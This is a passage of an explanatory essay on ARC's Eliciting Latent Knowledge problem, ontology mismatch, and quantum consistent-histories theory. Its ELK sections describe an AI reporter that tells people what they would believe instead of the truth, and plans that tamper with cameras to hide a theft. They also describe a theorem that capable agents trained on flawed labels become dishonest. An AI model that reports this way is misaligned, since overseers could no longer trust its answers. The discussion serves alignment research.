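Wentworth thinks some concepts are unlike "ghost". Trees, for example, form a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tree helps to predict others. An AI with a very different model would have reason to notice the same pattern. A method for matching concepts therefore needs to find the counterpart of "tree" and report that "ghost" has none. De Blanc's method, as it stands, can't report that a concept has no counterpart, because it always returns the best available map. One could check how badly that map fits, but someone would have to decide how bad a fit means that the concept has no counterpart.

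### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano suggested that a machine could learn what people's words refer to, and ARC's report examines ways it might learn the wrong thing. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A neural network called the predictor receives the first part of a camera recording and a plan of action, and predicts the rest of the recording. A search program then looks for plans whose predicted recordings look good to people. Some of these plans might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some way to predict accurately what the camera will show. Engineers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

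Christiano and colleagues assume for simplicity that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks, but with different variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag".

One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the point where the predictor places the diamond and answers with whichever of the person's options includes that point. Another, the human simulator, uses only the recording and the plan to work out what a person who saw them would believe. If a thief has left a perfect picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is still there.

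Engineers can train the reporter only on cases that people can label. If all the labels are correct, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and score equally well. If people make mistakes in labeling, the human simulator scores better. For example, if ten of 1,000 labels are wrong, a perfect direct translator matches 990 labels and a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000.

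Better training data solves only part of the problem. One person could tamper with the camera and supply the labels while another only watches the recording. This defeats a reporter that imitates the watcher, but not one that draws every conclusion a human could draw from the recording. Such a reporter would still miss a break-in based on physics that no human understands. People could try to learn that physics by adopting whatever model predicts best. But that model may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", a problem ARC calls ontology mismatch. People who adopted it would no longer know how to label anything except the recordings themselves.

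Christiano and colleagues worry far more about messy models whose parts don't correspond to any concept a person would recognise than about mismatches like the diamond maximizer's. They mention large language models as a possible case. They find examples from fundamental physics useful, but think an AI and its users are unlikely to be divided over, say, particles and strings.

Since the two reporters can behave identically in training, ARC looked for differences in how they work that training could penalise. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, so a penalty for complexity might eliminate it. But its size doesn't depend on the predictor, while the direct translator grows as the predictor's model gets larger and further from the human one, so beyond some point the direct translator is more complex. A penalty for computing time has a similar weakness, although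 the direct translator can save time by reusing inferences the predictor has already made. The report leaves open whether hard enough training questions would make honest reporting take less computation than simulating a human.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas and awarded $274,000. *ELK prize results* describes the main types among 197 proposals, with a counterexample to each. Some entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state, since a human simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or its theft is well hidden. However, a human simulator can also vary its answers by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories a person would believe. Another proposal required small changes in the predictor's state to produce only small changes in the answers. But if the predictor stores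 its knowledge as sentences, a change as small as inserting "not" can greatly change what the state represents.

These counterexamples show that a method could fail, not that it usually would. ARC chose this standard because it wanted a method that works whatever the predictor is like. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%.

ARC requires correct answers only to questions whose answer would be clear to anyone who knew what had happened. A thief running off with the diamond is a clear case, but someone replacing its atoms one by one over many years is not, and presumably neither is a diamond made of carbon-14. Christiano and colleagues hope that correct answers in the clear cases are enough for safety, because an AI that keeps people alive and well leaves them time to decide the unclear cases themselves.

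Their treatment of miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease, suggests an answer for some of Wentworth's missing objects. They would like the AI to say that miasma was present if ten guests at a party catch flu from one another and miasma is the only explanation their doctors have. If a poisoner attacked all ten, the AI should say that miasma was not the cause. The word then refers to whatever usually produces the pattern that people use it to explain. This might work for miasma, because there was a real pattern to explain, but it is harder to apply to ghosts.

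### A safety guarantee from easy cases

Some researchers responded to ARC by arguing that no automatic method can safely find human concepts from only a finite set of easy examples. They consider a yes-or-no question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, and a set E of easy cases that people can recognise and answer without error. The method takes a predictor and labelled cases from E, and produces a reporter that answers the question. The reporter must be safe, meaning that it never answers yes when the true answer is no, and useful, meaning that it correctly answers yes in at least one case outside E.

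Anyone with such a method could use it repeatedly. Because the reporter never says yes wrongly, its new yes answers are reliable labels. Adding them to E gives a larger set of examples, from which the method can produce another reporter that goes further. As long as suitable predictors can be found, the process can stop only when no true yes remains outside the set. It would then answer the question correctly in every case. (The process might also continue forever without getting there, since each round may add very little. The argument's proponents say that they haven't proved convergence.)

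They find this suspicious because of cases like a surgical robot that turns a dog into its exact mirror image, molecule by molecule. The dog would seem healthy and then starve, because its body could not digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, however, would be as good as the original. To extend "healthy" and "diamond" correctly to these cases, the method would need to know what people value in dogs and in diamonds. The examples contained only factual answers about easy cases, so it is unclear where the method would have gotten that knowledge.

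One can answer by giving up one of the premises:

- There may be no true boundary. If nothing about people or the world settles whether a mirror-image dog is healthy, no reporter can be right about it. One commenter proposed that the reporter should answer "ambiguous" in such cases, and that the AI should choose plans with a clear yes. The proponents reply that recognising when a concept has stopped working also takes knowledge of people's values.
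- The method may not always be able to go further. It might extend the examples to everything that follows from them under weak assumptions, and then stop. This could still cover most of the cases that matter in the vault.
- The guarantee may be less than absolute. If each round is safe with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, a hundred rounds are all safe with a probability of only about 37%. A method with a small risk of error can therefore be useful once without being safe to repeat.
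- Suitable predictors may run out. The argument needs a predictor whose internal state contains a simple clue to some new case in every round, and nobody has shown that training would keep producing them.

Another commenter objected that the argument begins with cases in which the question has a clear answer and ends with cases in which the question's meaning is in doubt. This objection seems right. If we exclude the unclear cases from the start, repeating the method yields only correct answers to clear questions, which is what ARC wanted, and where the knowledge came from is much less mysterious. Someone still has to say which cases are clear, and a person might wrongly include the mirror-image dog. The proponents themselves present the argument as a step towards an impossibility proof and say that they found no formal contradiction.

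### Results from 2026

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove an impossibility theorem about ARC's two reporters. They represent the environment as a graph of causes, decisions and rewards. They call an answer honest if it gives the most probable value under the agent's own model, and an agent robustly capable if it acts optimally however the probabilities in the environment shift.

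In their example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and an AI learns to predict the labels. If the engineer makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will be dishonest and give the engineer's answer. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would miss subtler bugs elsewhere, training may produce either an honest agent or one that imitates the engineer, and the two behave the same way during training.

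The theorem gives no probability for the bad outcome, and it applies only to training that does not favour some robustly capable agents over others. ARC's penalties for complexity and computing time are attempts to make training favour some of these agents, as is any method that inspects the network's internal state. The theorem therefore supports ARC's decision to look beyond behaviour, but it does not show that this approach will succeed.

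A practical attempt from the same year, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), trains a language model under a range of oversight standards and conditions its answers on the standard. In deployment, the engineers ask for the answers an ideal evaluator would approve, hoping that the model already knows what such an evaluator would know. But no ideal evaluator supplies labels in training, so the labels alone can't show whether the model has learned to report the truth or to imitate an unusually careful human.

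Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers share the same variables and names for them. Their result therefore holds even when there is no ontology identification problem. An AI could have a variable for "diamond" that matches the human one exactly and still report what people would believe about it. They note that honesty is hard to define without this assumption, because it is unclear what would count as an honest answer to a question about a variable with no counterpart in the agent's model.

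## Decoherent histories and the set selection problem

The questions in the Alignment Research Center's vault example are about sequences of events, such as the diamond being in the vault at noon and in a thief's bag by midnight. A reporter's answer is right or wrong because one such sequence took place. Quantum theory makes this harder to take for granted. We can assign probabilities to a list of alternative sequences only if the list passes a mathematical test. Very many lists pass, most can't be merged with one another, and the theory gives no reason to use one rather than another.

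### Physics without an outside observer

In textbook quantum theory, a system's state changes in two ways. Left alone, it follows the Schrödinger equation, which is deterministic. When someone measures the system, the state jumps at random, or "collapses", to its component in the subspace for the observed result, and the Born rule gives the probability of each result. Adlam (2023), in *Do We Have Any Viable Solution to the Measurement Problem?*, objects that collapse puts observers outside the theory, so nobody can understand them as part of ordinary physical reality.

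This does no harm in a laboratory, where the apparatus is outside the system under study. But a closed system, such as the whole universe, includes all its instruments and observers. Dowker and Kent point out in *Properties of Consistent Histories* that the standard Copenhagen interpretation assumes a classical measuring apparatus from the start, so it cannot describe the universe beyond the laboratory. Dropping collapse isn't enough to fix this, because the Schrödinger equation then produces a single vector for everything, usually a superposition in which a pointer shows several results, and no result has a probability.

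Robert Griffiths proposed a solution in 1984, and Roland Omnès developed it in a series of papers from 1988. Murray Gell-Mann and James Hartle published a very similar approach in 1990. Griffiths called his approach consistent histories, and Gell-Mann and Hartle called theirs decoherent histories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses "consistent histories" for both. Both approaches assign probabilities to sequences of properties that a system has, whether or not anyone measures them, and apply the same rules to measuring instruments as to other matter.

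### From projectors to probabilities

To build a set of histories, one chooses some times and a coarse-graining for each. Each history consists of one projector from the coarse-graining at each time, so two projectors at each of three times give 2³ = 8 histories.

Strasberg, Reinhard and Schindler (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All At Once*, give each history a vector, its branch state. Let U₁ be the change that the Schrödinger equation produces between the start and the first time, U₂ the change between the first and second times, and so on. For the history with property a, then b, then c, the branch state is

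|ψ(a, b, c)⟩ = P(c) U₃ P(b) U₂ P(a) U₁ |ψ⟩.

Reading from the right, we let the initial state evolve to the first time, keep only the component with property a, let that evolve to the second time, keep only the component with property b, and do the same for c. The branch states of all the histories add up to the system's full state at the last time.

The squared length of a branch state is a candidate for the history's probability. It equals the probability that a series of ideal measurements would give a, b and c in turn. But probabilities have to add up. If b and b′ are two alternatives at the second time, the probability of "a, then b or b′, then c" must be the sum of the probabilities of the two separate histories. One can also calculate it directly, by adding the two branch states and taking the squared length of the result. For any vectors v and w,

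|v + w|² = |v|² + |w|² + 2 Re⟨v|w⟩,

where ⟨v|w⟩ is their overlap, or inner product, and Re takes its real part. The last term is the interference between the histories. The two calculations agree when it is zero, as it is for perpendicular vectors.

The decoherence functional lists the overlap of every pair of branch states. A set of histories is consistent if the branch states of any two different histories have zero overlap, and the squared lengths of the branch states are then ordinary probabilities. Griffiths's original condition was weaker and restricted only the real parts of certain overlaps. Dowker and Kent, in *On the Consistent Histories Approach to Quantum Mechanics*, adopt the stronger condition partly because it leaves fewer consistent sets, and they don't want to exaggerate their complaint that there are too many.

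The double-slit experiment shows how a set of histories can fail. Particles pass through a barrier with two slits and land on a screen in bright bands, separated by dark bands where almost none land. In a simplified version, the particle leaves the slits in the state (|L⟩ + |R⟩)/√2, an equal superposition of left and right, and the screen has one bright place and one dark place. There are four histories, one for each combination of slit and place. Each branch state has length 1/2, so each history has a candidate probability of 1/4. At the bright place, the two branch states are the same vector, and their sum has squared length 1. At the dark place, they are opposite vectors and sum to zero, so the particle never lands there, even though the candidate probabilities of the two histories that end there add up to 1/2.

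Now suppose a stray photon bounces off the particle near the slits and ends up in one of two perpendicular states, depending on which slit the particle went through. The photon belongs to the closed system, so the branch states include it, and those for different slits are now perpendicular, an effect called decoherence. The particle lands at each place half of the time, which matches the candidate probabilities. Dowker and Kent call decoherence impressively efficient for large objects, even when only the faint microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang scatters off them.

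Decoherence is never perfect, so the overlaps for everyday variables are tiny rather than zero. Gell-Mann and Hartle accept a set of histories if no experiment could detect the discrepancy in its probabilities. Dowker and Kent would prefer exact rules in a fundamental theory, and expect that slightly adjusting the projectors would usually make such a set exactly consistent. Strasberg and colleagues doubt this would help, because the adjusted set would probably become inconsistent again if the initial state or the times changed.

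One could also ignore the test, because the squared lengths add up to 1 even in a set that fails it. Dowker and Kent find no logical contradiction in this, but the probability of an event would then depend on what other details the set included. A chemist calculating the rate of a reaction in a test tube might have to account for matter in distant nebulae. In a consistent set, the chemist can leave out such details and get the same answer.

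### Many sets and no rule for choosing

An example from Griffiths shows how much the choice of set can matter. A beam splitter puts a photon into an equal superposition of two channels, c and d. Detector C is at the end of channel c, and detector D is at the end of channel d. The photon and both detectors form one closed system. Griffiths describes it with three consistent sets, which are named in the table.

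| Set | Photon between beam splitter and detectors | Detectors at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition set | In a superposition of c and d | In a superposition of "only C fired" and "only D fired", with probability 1 |
| Detector set | In a superposition of c and d | C fired or D fired, each with probability 1/2 |
| Path set | In c or in d, each with probability 1/2 | The detector in the photon's channel fired |

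If detector C fires, one can infer with certainty in the path set that the photon was in channel c, and in the detector set that it was in the superposition. These conclusions can't be combined, for the same reason that spin up along z can't be combined with spin up along x. In the superposition set, one can't ask which detector fired. Physicists who want to know what their detectors did will avoid that set, but it satisfies the consistency condition as well as the other two do, and so do infinitely many other sets.

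The set selection problem, as Kent and McElwaine (1996) state it in *Quantum Prediction Algorithms*, is that a probabilistic prediction requires a choice of consistent set, but the formalism cannot identify any set as the physically interesting one. This is separate from the ordinary randomness of quantum theory. Once someone has chosen a set, its histories have probabilities and one can say that exactly one of them happens, but the sets themselves have no probabilities. Kent and McElwaine add that conditioning on a large body of data leaves the problem essentially unchanged.

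The set selection problem is still open. *Time and causality in quantum gravity* (2026) describes an infinite number of incompatible sets of histories and says the theory singles out none of them. According to *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026), the decoherent histories approach gives up any unique account of past quantum events. *Approximate Decoherence, Recoherence and Records in Isolated Quantum Systems* (2026) suggests that even selecting a set might not be enough. A space has room for many more nearly perpendicular vectors than exactly perpendicular ones, so an approximately consistent set may contain far more histories than there are distinguishable records of them. Anyone who selected a set would still have to explain which of its histories leave reliable records.

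Strasberg and colleagues give a rough count of the consistent sets. Let D be the dimension of the Hilbert space, L the number of times in each history, and M the number of classes in the coarse-graining at each time. There are M^L histories, so consistency imposes about M^(2L) constraints, one for each pair. They say the freedom to choose projectors grows like D^(2L). For anything humans can perceive, M is far smaller than D. The consistent sets are therefore a vanishing fraction of all sets, but they still form a family with roughly D^(2L) − M^(2L) adjustable parameters.

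The figure D^(2L) looks too high for the histories described here. Each coarse-graining has at most about D² adjustable parameters, and those for different times add rather than multiply, which gives about L × D². D^(2L) is the right order if we also allow more general histories, which don't break up into one property at each time. Even L × D² parameters leave plenty of freedom. For example, if D = 1,000, L = 5 and each coarse-graining divides the space into two halves, each division has 500,000 parameters, for a total of 2.5 million. By a formula in Dowker and Kent, consistency imposes at most 480 equations. Dowker and Kent also count sets as the same if they differ only by a rotation of the whole space, which removes at most another million parameters.

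The corrected count does imply a limit, because the number of constraints grows exponentially with L. Dowker and Kent prove a related limit. If the universe begins in a single state vector, a consistent set can have at most D histories with non-zero probability, because their branch states must all be perpendicular. In a finite-dimensional universe, chance events would therefore eventually run out, and everything after that would be deterministic. But for an everyday object, D has something like 10²³ digits, so the limit doesn't help choose among shorter histories.

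Strasberg and colleagues doubt that the surplus matters in practice. They expect most of these sets to lose consistency after a small change in the initial state, unlike sets built from slow, coarse variables.

### Sets without a joint distribution

Two classical coarse-grainings of the same system always have a common refinement, as parity and height do for the die, and a single probability distribution over its cells gives the right probabilities for both. Consistent sets often have no consistent common refinement. In the double-slit experiment, a set that specifies only the slit is consistent, and so is a set that specifies only the landing place, but a set that specifies both is inconsistent unless something decoheres the two paths. This conflict is between properties at different times, whereas the conflict that prevents an atom from having definite spin along both z and x is between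 two projectors at one moment. The combined set can be inconsistent even when every projector in one set commutes with every projector in the other.

For two sets, one can always write down a joint distribution, for instance by multiplying the probability of each slit by that of each landing place, but nothing in the physics supports those numbers. This is why Kent and McElwaine say that incompatible sets generally have no "physically sensible" joint distribution. With three sets, there may be no joint distribution at all, in which case no unknown rule could supply the missing joint probabilities.

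Dowker and Kent prove this with a two-state system such as the spin of a silver atom. Take three axes in one plane, at about 0, 37 and 53 degrees, and ask at three successive times whether the spin is up or down along each. The atom starts unpolarised, meaning that up and down are equally likely along any axis. Any two of the questions form a consistent set, with these probabilities that the answers differ:

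| Questions | Probability of different answers |
|---|---|
| First and second axes | 0.10 |
| Second and third axes | 0.02 |
| First and third axes | 0.20 |

Suppose all three questions had answers, with a joint distribution. Whenever the first and third answers differed, the second would have to differ from one of them. The probability that the first and third differ could therefore be at most 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12, but it is actually 0.20. Dowker and Kent reach the same result by solving for the joint probabilities, two of which would have to add up to −1/25. Three yes-or-no questions about a die could never produce such a table, because each face fixes all three answers.

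Griffiths accepts that incompatibility has no good classical counterpart, but denies that choosing a set is a problem for physics. A historian of Great Britain decides which subjects to cover, and a draftsman decides which side to draw an object from. No law of nature determines these choices, and they don't change what the historian or the draftsman is describing. In the same way, physicists choose a set that lets them answer their question, and one set can be more useful for this than another without being more correct. If a conditional probability can be calculated in several sets, it has the same value in each.

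This is a good answer for a physicist with a definite question about an experiment, although Kent has found pairs of sets that support opposite conclusions from the same data. It is less satisfying for someone who wants to know what will happen next, because people don't seem to choose whether tomorrow's world will contain tables or superpositions of tables the way a historian chooses what to write about.

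### A quasiclassical past and an open future

Gell-Mann and Hartle call a set of histories quasiclassical if it uses similar variables at successive times and those variables obey classical equations of motion to a good approximation, except when a quantum event disturbs them. Typical variables are the density of a chemical in a small volume or the position of a pointer. The term has no precise definition. A set for the solar system might specify which small region of space each planet's centre occupies at each time, and the probable histories would then follow the familiar orbits.

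Dowker and Kent argue that most consistent sets of histories have very little to do with a world like ours, and that most describe the universe with complicated projectors that correspond to nothing familiar. Their evidence is indirect. They rely on parameter counts and exact calculations in very small Hilbert spaces, because a full classification becomes very difficult beyond about three dimensions. They think anyone who expects the real universe to be different should explain why.

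Their result about the future is a proof. Suppose that the initial state is a single vector, and that a consistent set describes the world up to now but leaves something still to be decided by chance. Take any history in the set that has a non-zero probability, and let |h⟩ be its branch state, rescaled to length 1. Because the set leaves room for further events, there is also a vector |e⟩ of length 1 that is perpendicular to every branch state. For any angle θ, define

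|+⟩ = cos θ |h⟩ + sin θ |e⟩ and |−⟩ = sin θ |h⟩ − cos θ |e⟩.

These two vectors are perpendicular to each other and to all the other branch states. The set therefore stays consistent if we add a later event with three alternatives, |+⟩, |−⟩ and everything else. If the history described by |h⟩ has happened, |+⟩ follows with probability cos²θ and |−⟩ with probability sin²θ. Both probabilities are nonzero for every θ strictly between 0 and 90 degrees, and different angles generally give incompatible sets.

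The proof works however quasiclassical the past is. A set that describes tables, planets and pointers up to noon thus has a continuum of consistent continuations, and Dowker and Kent conclude that almost all of them are not quasiclassical. Consistency therefore gives no reason to expect the familiar world to continue after noon. The result doesn't show that the familiar world will probably end then, because the continuations have no probabilities.

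Omnès had hoped to avoid choosing a set by counting a statement as true only if it could be added, with probability 1, to every consistent set that contains the known facts. Dowker and Kent proved that no statement about the future passes this test if the initial state is a single vector and anything remains undecided, and Omnès accepted the criticism. Very little about the past passes either. If someone sees a tree standing at dusk and again at dawn, it follows that the tree stood overnight, but not that it was there last year or will be there tomorrow.

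Even a measurement supports fewer conclusions than textbook quantum theory suggests. In a small model by the same authors, a pointer shows that an atom is in state |w₁⟩ rather than |w₂⟩. The textbook account says that the atom is in |w₁⟩ from then on. But one can consistently add a later event that specifies whether the atom is in the superposition (|w₁⟩ + |w₂⟩)/√2. After that, one can no longer add an event that specifies whether it is in |w₁⟩, because the two alternatives for the superposition would interfere, as the paths through the two slits do.

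None of this conflicts with experiment. Dowker and Kent expect that for any realistic experiment, one of the consistent sets describes familiar physics and gives the standard predictions. For example, if we describe a bubble chamber by the densities of chemicals in small volumes, and a particle track appears, the track will be nearly straight when no external field acts on the particle. They object to having to assume such a description. The assumption even has to be made separately for each object, since a quasiclassical description of the Earth next Thursday almost certainly doesn't imply one of the Moon.

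### Creatures that gather information

Gell-Mann and Hartle tried to explain why people see a quasiclassical world without giving any set a special place in the laws of physics. They consider an information gathering and utilising system, or IGUS, which senses its surroundings, models them using some form of logical processing, and acts on the results. An IGUS is therefore an agent with a world model, and human beings are examples. It can use its records only if its surroundings behave regularly, and quasiclassical variables do. Gell-Mann and Hartle therefore say that an IGUS "evolves to exploit a particular quasiclassical domain or set of domains". In their account, people see tables instead of superpositions of tables because their ancestors evolved to use quasiclassical variables.

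Dowker and Kent reply that evolution alone is not enough. Our ancestors' history is part of the past. Sets can agree until noon and differ afterwards, and a description of a creature up to noon fits into all of them. If each of these sets described a separate copy of the creature, it would have no reason to expect a quasiclassical afternoon. Gell-Mann and Hartle, however, say that there is only one creature, whichever set one uses to describe it.

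Dowker and Kent answer that someone then has to say which variables make up the creature. The variables might cover everything inside its skin, only its brain, or its brain and some of its surroundings. One could describe the same person by the energy in each cell of a fine grid, or in each cell of the same grid shifted by half a cell, and neither description refines the other. Two sets might even describe a creature identically for half its life and then diverge, with the creature gathering and using information in both. The formalism doesn't determine which set the creature should use to predict its own future.

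Dowker and Kent's main objection is that the argument needs a theory of experience that nobody has. Such a theory would take a description of a creature and return the projectors that describe its experience. It would also have to be stated in the language of histories, since a theory that began with quasiclassical brains would assume what it was meant to explain. Dowker and Kent agree that, in practice, there is no reason to think that people's experience involves anything but a quasiclassical description of the brain. But they regard this as an assumption separate from the claim that brains evolved.

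The evolutionary argument seems to give a good reason why a creature within a quasiclassical set would come to model the world in quasiclassical terms. But it doesn't explain why that set, rather than another containing the same creature, should describe what happens to the creature next. Someone who agrees with Griffiths that sets are only tools for answering questions may not think this needs explaining.

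Gell-Mann and Hartle also suggested that creatures in different quasiclassical domains could communicate if their domains shared some coarse variables. Dowker and Kent test this by imagining three creatures. Each pair might have a consistent set describing both of them and their messages. But as with the three spin axes, the three sets may have no joint distribution. There would then be no probabilities for what all three creatures experience together, even though each pair seemed to be in contact.

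Dowker and Kent would rather add to quantum theory a law that selects a set of histories. Gell-Mann and Hartle hoped that some measure of classicality would be far higher for one group of nearly equivalent sets than for all the others. When Kent and McElwaine reviewed the problem in 1996, no one had defined such a measure precisely.

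## Opposite conclusions from the same data

In *Consistent Sets Yield Contrary Inferences in Quantum Theory* (1997), Kent showed that two people who use different consistent sets of histories can start from the same data and be certain that a system had different properties, even though those properties would normally exclude each other. This makes it harder to accept Griffiths's view that different sets answer different questions about the same system, so no law is needed to select one.

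Kent distinguishes three relations between projectors P and Q:

- They are complementary if they don't commute, like the projectors for spin up along z and spin up along x.
- They are contradictory if P = 1 − Q, so that each is the exact denial of the other.
- They are contrary if they are perpendicular, so that PQ = QP = 0, but together leave some possibilities out.

Griffiths illustrates the difference between contrary and contradictory statements with the location of a queen. "The queen is in London" and "the queen is in Cambridge" are contrary, because both are false if she is somewhere else. "The queen is in London" and "the queen is not in London" are contradictory.

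Physicists already knew that different sets could lead to complementary conclusions, such as the two about the photon in Griffiths's beam-splitter example. Contrary projectors, however, commute, so a single measurement can test both properties.

### Three boxes

The simplest example comes from Aharonov and Vaidman, who published it in 1991 for a different purpose. A particle can be in one of three boxes, represented by perpendicular states |1⟩, |2⟩ and |3⟩, and its state doesn't change unless someone disturbs it. It starts in the state |i⟩, and a later measurement finds it in the state |f⟩, where

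|i⟩ = (|1⟩ + |2⟩ + |3⟩)/√3 and |f⟩ = (|1⟩ + |2⟩ − |3⟩)/√3.

The overlap ⟨f|i⟩ is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3, so the measurement gives this result with probability 1/9. The question is where the particle was between preparation and measurement.

The box-1 set of histories specifies whether the particle is in box 1 at the middle time and whether it is in |f⟩ at the end. If the particle is in box 1, the middle projection leaves |1⟩/√3, and the final one leaves |f⟩/3, which has squared length 1/9. If it is not in box 1, the middle projection leaves (|2⟩ + |3⟩)/√3, whose overlap with |f⟩ is (1 − 1)/3 = 0, so the final projection leaves nothing. The table gives the squared lengths for all four histories.

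| Middle time | Final state is f | Final state is not f |
|---|---|---|
| In box 1 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| Not in box 1 | 0 | 6/9 |

This set is consistent because histories with different endings are perpendicular and the two histories in each column have zero overlap. Given that the particle ended in |f⟩, the probability that it had been in box 1 is therefore (1/9)/(1/9 + 0) = 1.

Swapping the labels of boxes 1 and 2 changes neither |i⟩ nor |f⟩. The box-2 set, which specifies whether the particle is in box 2, therefore has the same table with "box 2" in place of "box 1". Someone who uses this set concludes from the same initial and final states that the particle was certainly in box 2.

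A set that specifies which of the three boxes the particle is in isn't consistent, so it can't settle the matter. Its branch states ending in |f⟩ are |f⟩/3, |f⟩/3 and −|f⟩/3, which interfere. Their squared lengths add up to 3/9, although the probability of ending in |f⟩ is only 1/9. A set that specifies only whether the particle is in box 3 is also inconsistent, because its two branch states ending in |f⟩, −|f⟩/3 and 2|f⟩/3, interfere.

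Halliwell (2017), in *Incompatible Multiple Consistent Sets of Histories and Measures of Quantumness*, compares this to a three-slit experiment. At one point on the screen, the wave from slit 3 exactly cancels the wave from either slit 1 or slit 2 alone. A detector there registers nothing when only slit 1 or only slit 2 is covered, but it registers particles from slit 3 when both are covered. This is ordinary behaviour for waves, though it would be baffling for classical particles.

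Multiplying the two sets' probabilities would make the particle certain to be in both boxes. If it can be in only one box, the probabilities for boxes 1 and 2 are each 1, so box 3 would need a probability of −1 to bring the total to 1. Halliwell concludes that no genuine probability distribution covers both sets.

*History operators in quantum mechanics* (2018) considers what happens when one opens the boxes and looks, counting only the runs that end in |f⟩. In those runs, a detector placed only in box 1 always finds the particle, and so does a detector placed only in box 2. If one looks in all three boxes, the particle turns up in each a third of the time. These are three different experiments, and looking can disturb the particle. *Quantum influences and event relativity* (2024) notes that standard quantum theory can always explain the paradox by the observer's influence, whereas in consistent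 histories the paradox arises even when nobody looks.

Kent's general version works for any system whose Hilbert space has at least three dimensions, if the overlap λ between the initial and final states is nonzero and has size at most 1/3. The three boxes are therefore the borderline case. A property P is certain in its set if ⟨f|P|i⟩ equals λ. If two perpendicular properties both meet this condition, each contributes λ to the overlap, so the rest of the space must contribute −λ. The sizes of these three contributions can't add up to more than 1, so the size of λ is at most 1/3. Kent also shows that, with smaller overlaps and more dimensions, any number of mutually contrary properties can each be certain in a different set.

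### A goal about box 1

As an illustration that doesn't come from the physics literature, suppose an agent has a goal that is worth 1 if the particle was in box 1 and 0 otherwise. Before the final measurement, the goal's expected value is 1/9 + 2/9 = 1/3. After the measurement finds |f⟩, its value in the box-1 set is 1.

The goal is undefined in the box-2 set, which contains the properties "in box 2" and "not in box 2" but not "in box 1". The goal has the value 0 only if the agent adds the rule that a particle in box 2 is not in box 1.

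The same rule is harmless for a die. Someone who tracks only whether a die shows a 2 can still infer that a 2 is not a 1, because their description and the list of individual faces have a common refinement. For the particle, the rule holds in any set that includes both boxes, but Griffiths points out that no consistent set with both boxes can also include |i⟩ at the start and |f⟩ at the end. An agent that applies the rule here therefore combines it with a conclusion it could only have reached in a different set.

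A bet would not settle the matter. Hartle (2008), in *Quantum Mechanics with Extended Probabilities*, treats probabilities as instructions for fair betting and requires a record that shows who won. Such a record is a set of perpendicular alternatives that match the histories exactly. In the box-1 set, the record of "in box 1, then |f⟩" is |f⟩ itself. By the same definition, |f⟩ is also the record of "in box 2, then |f⟩" in the box-2 set. A bookmaker who finds |f⟩ would therefore pay out on box 1 in one set and on box 2 in the other.

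Nobody can settle a bet on all three boxes, because an inconsistent set of histories has no record that could settle it. Hartle assigns "extended probabilities", which can be negative, to histories in such sets. *Linear Positivity and Virtual Probability* assigns −1/9 to the history in which the particle is in neither box 1 nor box 2 and ends in |f⟩. Dividing by the probability of |f⟩ gives the −1 for box 3. Hartle advises against betting with such numbers. Someone who bet using −1 as a probability would consider it fair to pay a dollar now and another dollar if the particle was in box 3, and would lose either way.

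### Why predictions don't clash

Kent shows that in ordinary quantum theory the clash affects only inferences about the past. If the data make a future property P certain in some set, then the branch state for the data lies entirely within P's subspace at the time P refers to, so it has no component in any perpendicular subspace. Any property contrary to P therefore has probability 0 in every set that includes that contrary property. This argument doesn't apply to the three boxes, because there the data include the final result. Conditioning on that result keeps only the part of each branch state that lies along |f⟩, and how those parts cancel depends on which question one asked about the middle time.

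Gell-Mann and Hartle considered a generalised quantum theory in which the universe has a fixed final condition as well as an initial one. Contrary predictions become possible in this theory, where the final condition has the same role as |f⟩ in the example.

Kent considers statements about the past the most interesting use of consistent histories, because they let cosmologists assign probabilities to events that happened before anything classical existed. Scientists who worried only about predictions would give up this use. Kent also thinks the approach is weakest at prediction, because of the set selection problem.

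In *Quantum histories without contrary inferences*, Losada and Laura (2014) avoid the clash with a stricter rule. They allow a set of histories only if all its projectors commute when translated to a common time, whatever the initial state. This reduces each allowed set to the case of a single moment, where the probabilities of two contrary properties can't add up to more than 1. However, the projector for box 1 doesn't commute with the one for |f⟩. The rule therefore excludes both the box-1 set and the box-2 set, and nobody can infer anything about where this particle was.

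### Reasoning within one set

Griffiths's defence is the single framework rule, where "framework" means a consistent set. Under this rule, any reasoning from data to conclusions about a quantum system is valid only within one framework. A physicist may use the box-1 set or the box-2 set, but may not combine their conclusions. Griffiths considers combining them the same mistake as combining the two conclusions about the photon in the beam splitter. It is harder to spot here because the projectors for the two boxes commute and the incompatibility comes from the consistency condition.

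On this view, Kent has not found any contrary inferences. "In box 1" and "in box 2" can be contrary in the logical sense only within a set that contains both, and in that set neither follows from the data. Griffiths and Hartle make the same argument in their *Comment on "Consistent Sets Yield Contrary Inferences in Quantum Theory"*. They suggest calling such projectors "perpendicular", a word with no logical connotations. They accept that Kent's examples are mathematically correct, and they don't claim that consistent histories is the only theory that works. In a separate paper, Griffiths concedes that a theory that defined "contrary" across different sets would deserve Kent's criticism.

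Kent replied in *Consistent Sets and Contrary Inferences* that the rule avoids contradiction too easily. It would protect any scheme that assigns probabilities to sets of histories, even one that ignores the consistency condition. For example, if we accept the inconsistent three-box set and rescale its squared lengths, the probability that the particle was outside box 1 is 2/3, but in the box-1 set it is 0. These numbers contradict each other, but someone who reasons within only one set will never get both. Kent agrees that the examples don't logically refute consistent histories. The dispute is over whether its rules are natural and whether the pictures they produce are plausible.

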